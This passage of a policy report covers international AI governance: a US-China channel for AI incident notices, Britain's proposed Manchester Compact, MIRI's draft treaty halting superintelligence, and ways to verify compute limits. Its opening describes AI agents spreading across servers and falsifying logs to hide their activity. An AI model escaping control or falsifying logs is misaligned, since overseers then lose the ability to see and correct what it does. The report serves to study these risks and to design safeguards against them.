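| **Countermeasures** | The company has cancelled the agents' passwords and asks China to disconnect affected servers | To avoid working against the company's efforts |
| **Contact** | An engineer on call, with an update every two hours | To ask questions and report new sightings |

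Agents could realistically falsify logs, since those that broke into Hugging Face reportedly did this to try to hide their activity. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal, so an escape across borders would have some precedent.

A government that had ordered the attack could send the same notice as a cover story. China would therefore trust the identifying marks more than any assurance, because its engineers could look for them on their own machines. But more precise details also reveal more, possibly including an unrepaired flaw that the agents had exploited or the abilities of a model that the company had not released. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect such information.

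Washington also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. Under his trigger, the governments could send a notice after the first break-in, when the agents occupied 50 servers. If they instead waited for serious harm, and the hospital failed after two days, they would send it when the agents occupied 12,800. A lower threshold would bring more false alarms, so the governments might agree to send a short provisional notice first, then add details or withdraw it a few hours later.

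## Britain's proposed Manchester Compact and the role of middle powers

The United States and China are holding their talks without some 190 other countries, all of which could suffer if frontier AI caused a disaster. Some of these countries are middle powers, which have diplomatic or economic weight but no independent developer at the frontier. Middle powers therefore can't slow the race by restraining their own AI development. They have to change what the United States and China do, and in late 2026 Britain was trying to lead that effort.

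### Burnham's four safeguards

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

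The next day Burnham asked governments to agree on four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of malicious users.

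He wants the G20 group of large economies to turn them into a "Manchester Compact". None of the four limits what companies may build or how fast. The first would probably be easy to sign, since Xi and Bessent have both spoken in favour of human control. The third is harder, because governments would have to give outsiders access. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China can't accept checks that give third parties access to its models' confidential weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Six American companies have already agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, so the US government seems to object less to inspection than to international control of it.

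### A year of negotiations

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The institute publishes proposed technical standards, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami |
| December or January | The leaders' negotiators, known as sherpas, meet for the first time |
| March 2027 | The sherpas meet again, and usually settle the outline of a deal around then |
| 27–28 November 2027 | The leaders meet in Manchester |

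Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone once doubled every eight months. By February the institute estimated that it was doubling in under five months. At that rate, the tasks would become more than five times as long between Burnham's announcement and the summit.

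The safeguards are also still vague. According to a Politico article that the Greek news site enikos.gr retold in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham and his team were working on them the weekend before he presented them. An MP from his own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Some people in government have a two-stage plan that starts with technical standards that companies could largely oversee themselves, followed later by a formal agreement on regulation. They expect the United States, China or both to resist the agreement.

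Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation. But Brown's partners had just watched their banks fail, whereas AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. One of Politico's sources said that a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November convinced Burnham that things were getting serious. He told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was behind it.

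### Trump's objection and the British reply

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he refused to stifle AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the Justice Department would watch it closely.

A few hours later, Burnham said that decisions about frontier AI were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged to elected governments, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up a single set of global principles. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham promised a measured approach and pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks.

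The United States has acted on its objection. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies. Later in September their ministers backed the American "Carolina Principles", which oppose new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the ministers' meeting that governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. This approach makes sense for harms that people can repair afterwards, and it avoids burdening useful products because of fears that may prove groundless. It is less suited to the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, because people might be unable to undo that harm once it occurred.

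A government could support both the Carolina Principles and Burnham's safeguards, because the safeguards don't require a new international regulator. That makes the compact easier to sign but leaves open who would check compliance.

### What the summer's meetings produced

Burnham's proposal followed a summer of AI diplomacy, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

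The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Évian in France on 15–17 June. They invited the heads of AI companies to lunch and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own framework for companies to report how they manage AI risks. China is not a member of the G7, so even a stronger text would not have constrained it.

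The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July, and all 193 member states could take part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about their own lack of AI than about how much the leading states build.

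A UN scientific panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. It made no policy recommendations because its leaders feared that these would politicise its evidence.

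Meanwhile, both leading states were building groups of their own. The United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and, with 34 other countries, issued a statement favouring growth. In Shanghai, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Several experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Chinese organisation was mostly for show, and some feared that the two groups together would divide the world further.

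### Everyone, or only the willing

An agreement that needs everyone's consent can only be as strong as its most reluctant member will accept. Suppose five countries are negotiating how long a company must wait before selling a new model. Three would accept up to 90, 60 and 30 days, but the two that build all the frontier models would accept none. If all five must agree, there is no wait. The other three could agree on 30 days among themselves, but a rule that covers only their own companies would delay no frontier models. A rule that covers every model sold in the three countries would delay those sales by 30 days, but the two countries that build them could keep training and using their models at home.

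Chatham House warns that the search for consensus at the UN can reduce a text to the lowest common denominator. But even a weak text doesn't guarantee that every country will sign. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Computer Weekly quotes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who complained that the statement contained no tools for holding companies accountable. G20 leaders also went ahead without the United States when they adopted a declaration covering AI in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

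Finland and Norway instead began with the leaders who were willing to sign. On 21 September 2026 they published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want mandatory testing before companies deploy models and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

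The call does not ask anyone to slow down. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it is also not binding and contains no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But according to enikos.gr's *AI: 22 χώρες ζητούν να παραμείνει «υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»*, he wants to leave open whether it would belong to the UN, so that nobody rejects it for that reason alone.

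Critics at home attacked Burnham for not signing. The former minister Darren Jones suspected that Britain was staying close to the United States partly to protect its institute's special access to American models. Burnham replied that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

Britain joined another voluntary group on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands, and nine companies. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

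Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the US government didn't. A willing group can therefore reach some of the important companies even without US participation. Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign, nor did any Chinese developer, and the signatories face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

Europeans could lead a coalition of this kind and keep it open to anyone who accepts its terms. The Arctic fishing ban grew similarly, from five coastal states to ten parties. But those five included the United States and Russia, so the founders could keep some of the most important fleets out themselves. A coalition of middle powers would have to attract its most important members later, with something they want or fear to lose.

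### What middle powers can offer or withhold

| Lever | Effect on Washington | Effect on Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | Small, and Washington can restrict access to models | Small, because foreigners can freely test only models that China has released |
| Market rules | Moderate on testing and disclosure, small on speed | Smaller, because downloadable models are hard to keep out |
| Chip equipment | Potentially large, but very costly to use | Large, but middle powers have already used much of it |

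Britain's best asset is its testing institute, which gives the country "international standing that capital cannot buy", according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's help to companies and other countries. Shared tests could bring governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which would help if they are racing because they disagree about it.

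But the institute depends on companies to show it their models before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. British officials played down the request and said no country could tackle these risks alone. Britain can hardly act as an honest broker on test results that the United States, one of the two rivals, can withhold.

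Market rules give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit, $2 billion of it in countries that require outside tests. If the tests cost $100 million, it will pay for them. But if those countries demanded a slowdown that cost it $5 billion elsewhere, it would lose less by leaving their markets. Such rules can therefore increase testing and openness, but they probably can't slow the race much.

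The European Union has the largest market among the middle powers, but it has postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Chatham House finds that few other countries have copied the EU's approach, and that Europeans fear an American backlash. Washington can also keep American models out of foreign markets. Earlier in 2026, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

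The Netherlands has the most leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already keeps those machines out of China, so it can't threaten Beijing with a new ban. It could offer to relax the existing one in return for restraint, much as the United States offered Canada sealskins, but Washington would almost certainly object.

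The Dutch could in theory put pressure on the United States by withholding machines and spare parts from the factories, mostly in Taiwan, that make chips for American companies. This would slow the growth of compute, though not at once, because the factories already have many machines. But ASML relies on American parts, and the Netherlands relies on American technology and military protection. The country joined Pax Silica in June, which suggests it would rather cooperate with Washington. Other middle powers also depend on the United States. In November the United States began requiring licences for most exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

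### Waiting for a crisis

This dependence is part of what Chatham House calls a geopolitical deadlock. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain them. China won't open its models to inspectors. Middle powers worry about being cut off from the technology, so they are less willing to support strict rules. Chatham House therefore expects that serious international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

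If that is right, Britain's work could be useful even if Trump and Xi reject the compact in 2027. After a serious accident, governments would need common definitions of an incident, tests they already trust and a text they could sign within days. The institute's standards and the Paris framework could provide some of these. But this preparation only helps if people are still in control after the crisis, and the institute's directors worry that they might not be.

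## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, led by the United States and China

If a crisis persuaded governments to stop the race, they would need a text to negotiate from. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a fifteen-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic for humanity. The proposal appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026.

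Members of the treaty would stop making general-purpose AI more capable but could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, because the drafters think making a superintelligence safe will be hard. They define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce one, so members would treat all unauthorised development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build one.

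### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body would keep registers of chips, review training plans and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

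Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gave other countries much more say. Its council had 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions needed only a majority. Scher and colleagues now prefer a small council because it can react faster, but middle powers would have to obey rules they can't vote on.

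Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status would complicate membership. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States.

### How much training the draft allows

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Anyone could train a new model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. They would need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

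According to MIRI's *Summary*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. The ban would therefore start well below the frontier. The drafters chose a low limit partly because methods improve each year, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

Suppose one French company wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP and another wants to use 10²⁵. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia AI chip that the drafters use as a unit of computing power.

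| | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Time on 16 H100 chips** | 73 days | 20 years |
| **Time on 10,000 H100 chips** | Under 3 hours | 12 days |
| **Before training** | The company submits its code, data and compute estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | France must forbid the run |
| **During training** | The company uses only approved methods, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model or order a pause | If the company has started anyway, France must stop the run and report it |
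| **Exceptions** | Approval may be almost automatic for safe uses such as medicine | The technical body may allow a run for a safe special purpose, such as self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects |

Either inspector could block the first company's model, and the draft gives France no vote on the matter.

A separate rule would cap further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would thus need approval if it created a new model but would be illegal if it improved an old one. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people had downloaded many of them. No treaty could take those copies back, but it could try to limit how much anyone improves them.

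### Duties on chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft treaty would give each member 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The drafters exempt smaller clusters because even 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

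Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but they would need approval to move the chips, normally with 14 days' notice. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction. The technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap yearly production so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty.

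Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing, though the methods for this have their own technical problems. If inspectors couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Banned research

A limit on computation alone would weaken every year as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

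The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or otherwise get around the limits;
- better techniques for making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish the forbidden work, and each would need a national agency to punish violators. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI in general.

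The nearest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce, because the knowledge is already spread across private companies. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing.

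### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues think a joint halt by the United States and China might last only a couple of years if it did nothing about other countries. The treaty would therefore pressure outsiders from the start.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds that members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. The fur seal treaty had a similar mix of closed markets and shared income. Withholding chips should work better than closing markets, since an outsider can't easily make its own chips and those it already has will wear out.

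This pressure depends on getting every country with many chips to join early. MIRI expects most of them to join because they rely on trade with the United States or China. It admits that countries outside the treaty could keep improving algorithms, though it thinks one with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. Members would discourage their researchers from moving to such countries, and researchers who did banned work there would risk arrest.

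### From suspicion to force

The draft sets short deadlines for disputes, because AI changes quickly:

1. A member that suspects a violation tells the accused country, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If doubts remain, the council can order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
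4. As a last resort, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the facility.

A country that used force would need credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. It would have to explain its action publicly, avoid harming civilians where it could, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the treaty as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps and act without the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards.

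This procedure has a serious gap because the council can order an inspection or find a violation only if the United States and China both agree, so each can block the process when it is the suspect. The procedure would work against a secret project in France but might stop at the first step if the project were American or Chinese. The accuser could then only rely on its own spies, threaten to leave the treaty, or use force. The 15-member council in the earlier version could have approved an inspection by majority vote, but neither great power would be likely to sign a treaty that let smaller countries outvote it.

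Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that a clear warning deters cheating. They point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A promise not to retaliate would be much less reliable after an attack on a data centre in China or the United States.

### Clauses from earlier arms treaties

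| Part of the draft | Precedent |
|---|---|
| **A numerical limit** | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons |
| **A limit below what members already do** | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships |
| **A register of chips** | Under START I (1991), the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were |
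| **Inspection of chip factories** | The treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites |
| **Inspections at short notice** | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request one anywhere on another member's territory |
| **Supervised use in return for restraint** | The NPT gives members access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection |

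The drafters say these precedents show what states have been willing to sign, but that doesn't prove the clauses would work for AI. The earlier treaties could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and most other countries kept to it. The drafters' reasoning implies that a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once.

### A treaty that allows development under audit

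Some proposals would regulate large training runs without banning them all. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review many of them and find that most use a compute threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, to 10²⁵ FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI. Scholefield and colleagues propose their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which crossing the threshold leads to an audit.

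| | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Approval above 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ | A threshold that government AI safety institutes would set and revise |
| **Duties** | Developers submit their plans, and countries gather their chips and restrict research | Developers let auditors examine their models, security and management, and cloud companies identify their customers |
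| **Penalties** | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The country must pause a model that the institutes find too risky, but the proposal sets no penalty for a country that refuses |

Under the conditional treaty, the second French company could do its 10²⁵ FLOP run as long as the institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. Society would lose fewer useful models, and governments would probably find the treaty easier to sign.

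However, it relies heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own warning that evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe. If an audit missed a danger, the dangerous model would already exist. Each government would also be responsible for pausing its own companies' models, including ones it wanted for its armed forces. MIRI's draft doesn't rely on such judgements, but it would ban many harmless models.

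### Leaving the treaty and lifting the limits

MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack any later attempt to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave to race would have little reason to give up this hardware first. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

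The members might also agree to end the halt because AI had become safe enough. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global supervision. They leave the details open.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for similar conditions in earlier weapons and environmental treaties. None of those treaties defined what success would bring it to an end, so Finke graded the options for AI. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks the real danger, and "freedom" means how much control each country keeps over its own policy.

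| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Easy to verify? | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed date** | Low | High | Medium |
| **Extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High |
| **No serious AI incidents** | Medium | High | Medium |
| **A single global AI project** | Medium | High | Low |
| **Progress in safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium |

Vague conditions are dangerous because many people would have an interest in how governments interpret them. AI companies could make billions if the limits rose, so they would try to satisfy the wording whether or not the danger had passed. Opponents of AI could, for example, cause incidents to keep the limits in place. Governments would also disagree about whether "extraordinary events" had occurred. The United States used an "extraordinary events" clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries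 still don't accept North Korea's departure from the NPT.

Even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding one trick that worked in all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such tricks within five days. If the treaty had required only the first test, it would have raised the limits too early.

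Finke proposes a five-year treaty that would impose the limits while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice, since builders have finished a large AI data centre in about that time and an outsider might catch up while a member waited to leave.

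MIRI's draft keeps the limits in place until the United States and China both agree to raise them, so the more cautious government decides. Finke's treaty expires unless its members agree to renew it, which gives more power to the government that is more eager to resume. Finke's version might be easier for governments to sign for that reason, but it protects them less if safety research takes longer than five years.

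### The costs the drafters admit

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would deprive the world of some of AI's benefits. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and new specialised ones, but they would go without the benefits of more capable general models. The drafters think this loss is justified even if the risk of extinction is "only" 10%. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller may reasonably disagree.

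The United States would also give up its lead. It couldn't use its larger stock of chips to train better models, and Chinese companies could reach the same limits. American companies would, however, keep the stronger models they had already trained. Both countries would risk exposing secrets to each other's inspectors, and technology companies and their investors would lose money.

The drafters also admit that an authoritarian government could abuse the treaty's powers. It would have a list of AI researchers, legal grounds to question them, and all large AI clusters gathered in a few places it could monitor. They answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply assumes that somebody could control one, which the drafters consider unlikely with current methods. Their stronger argument is that humanity could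 survive even terrible abuse of the treaty, but not extinction. They would also limit the powers of the authorities enforcing the treaty and make those authorities' work more open.

### Objections from outside

The most damaging objection is that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how soon a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall below the treaty's limits if research continued.

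| Yearly fall in computation needed | Under 10²⁴ (no longer banned outright) | Under 10²² (no approval needed) |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| **60 times** | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The drafters would respond by banning the research behind these savings and lowering the limits if some progress continues. But with lower limits, governments would also have to look for smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could still monitor known chips and track new ones, but that the search for hidden chips would fail first. The treaty would therefore depend increasingly on its research ban, which is one of the hardest parts to check.

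One of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. In August 2025, the draft assumed that existing models couldn't do much to speed up AI research, so people could safely go on using them. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, a ban on large training runs would leave an important source of progress in place, and interviews with human researchers wouldn't reveal what the models were working on.

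Barnett, one of the four drafters, agrees that governments would then also have to control how people use such models. That would be much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few, and no country can prove that it has deleted every copy. The draft would probably need a much stricter article on the use of existing models before anyone signed it today.

Another objection is that proposals of this kind depend on devices, such as reliable meters built into chips, that aren't yet good enough (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Scher and colleagues expect the best versions to take two to five years. Until then, they would rely on inspectors in the data centres and switch off whatever the inspectors couldn't check. This addresses the technical problem but makes the treaty more intrusive and expensive in its first years.

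*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives much less argument that a treaty is the best remedy, or that governments must adopt it now, than that superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap by arguing that chips will spread if governments wait, and that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it exists. These are good reasons to prepare early, but a government could prepare without halting development yet. Barnett's paper recommends cheaper measures that would keep a later halt possible.

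There is little sign that either government wants such a treaty. The drafters acknowledge this and describe how to reach one in stages. The two countries would first make joint declarations and start tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other before large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. The incident channel the two countries plan resembles part of the second stage, but neither government seems to have offered to announce its training runs.

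## Checking that states keep to limits on AI

Before a government gave up frontier training under such a treaty, it would want evidence that its rival had done the same. Suppose the United States and China each want to confirm that the other isn't secretly training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what they are being used for, and watch for research that makes the same model possible with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection, so checks that would catch a careless company may not be enough.

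### How many chips a secret run needs

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report how much computing each customer does:

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The secret run therefore needs about 2,900 H100s. It would need 1,160 at full speed, which the training times given for the draft treaty assume. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, is a little over twice as fast as the H100.

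| | H100 chips | B200 chips | Power for the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's algorithms (10²⁵ FLOP)** | 2,900 | 1,300 | 2.9 megawatts |
| **Algorithms ten times as efficient (10²⁴ FLOP)** | 290 | 130 | 0.3 megawatts |

A state willing to wait 200 days would need half as many chips. All these numbers are tiny compared with the world's roughly 20 million AI chips.

### Counting chips

Each country would declare its data centres and the serial numbers of its chips. Inspectors would then visit, check a random sample of the chips, and install cameras and guarded exits so that no chip could leave unnoticed. If China declared a million chips and 2,900 were missing, inspectors who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

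Random checks can't find chips that a country never declared, so inspectors would also need production records. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory to a data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for more than 300 secret runs like the one in the example.

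The other approach is to look for hidden data centres. Satellites can detect large ones by their cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of that size. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. With today's algorithms, the secret run needs only 2.9 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss it. After a tenfold improvement in those algorithms, the chips would fit into about three 12-metre containers, with cooling units like those on ordinary shops and offices.

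Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw steady loads of that size, and millions of businesses use as much power as a small cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if a state tried seriously to conceal them. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public studies suggest. Even so, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on finding buildings.

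A state could also rent chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing twice a year and share information, so that nobody can avoid attention by spreading work among several companies. A 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports, so a treaty would need more frequent reports.

### What the declared chips are doing

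Inspectors could read the code running on the chips. This needs no new technology, but it exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, so researchers have looked for methods that reveal less.

One option is to limit the connections between machines. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model that answers in text sends out very little. Inspectors could require chips to be arranged in pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Suppose a pod may send one megabyte per second, roughly enough for each of its 128 chips to produce 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. If several pods trained a model with 100 billion parameters in the usual way, each pod would have to share about 200 gigabytes after every step. At that speed, this would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

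A single pod of H100s could still train a model on its own, but would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model in seven or eight months, so the pods would have to be smaller. The limits would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and they might stop working if researchers found ways to train with much less communication.

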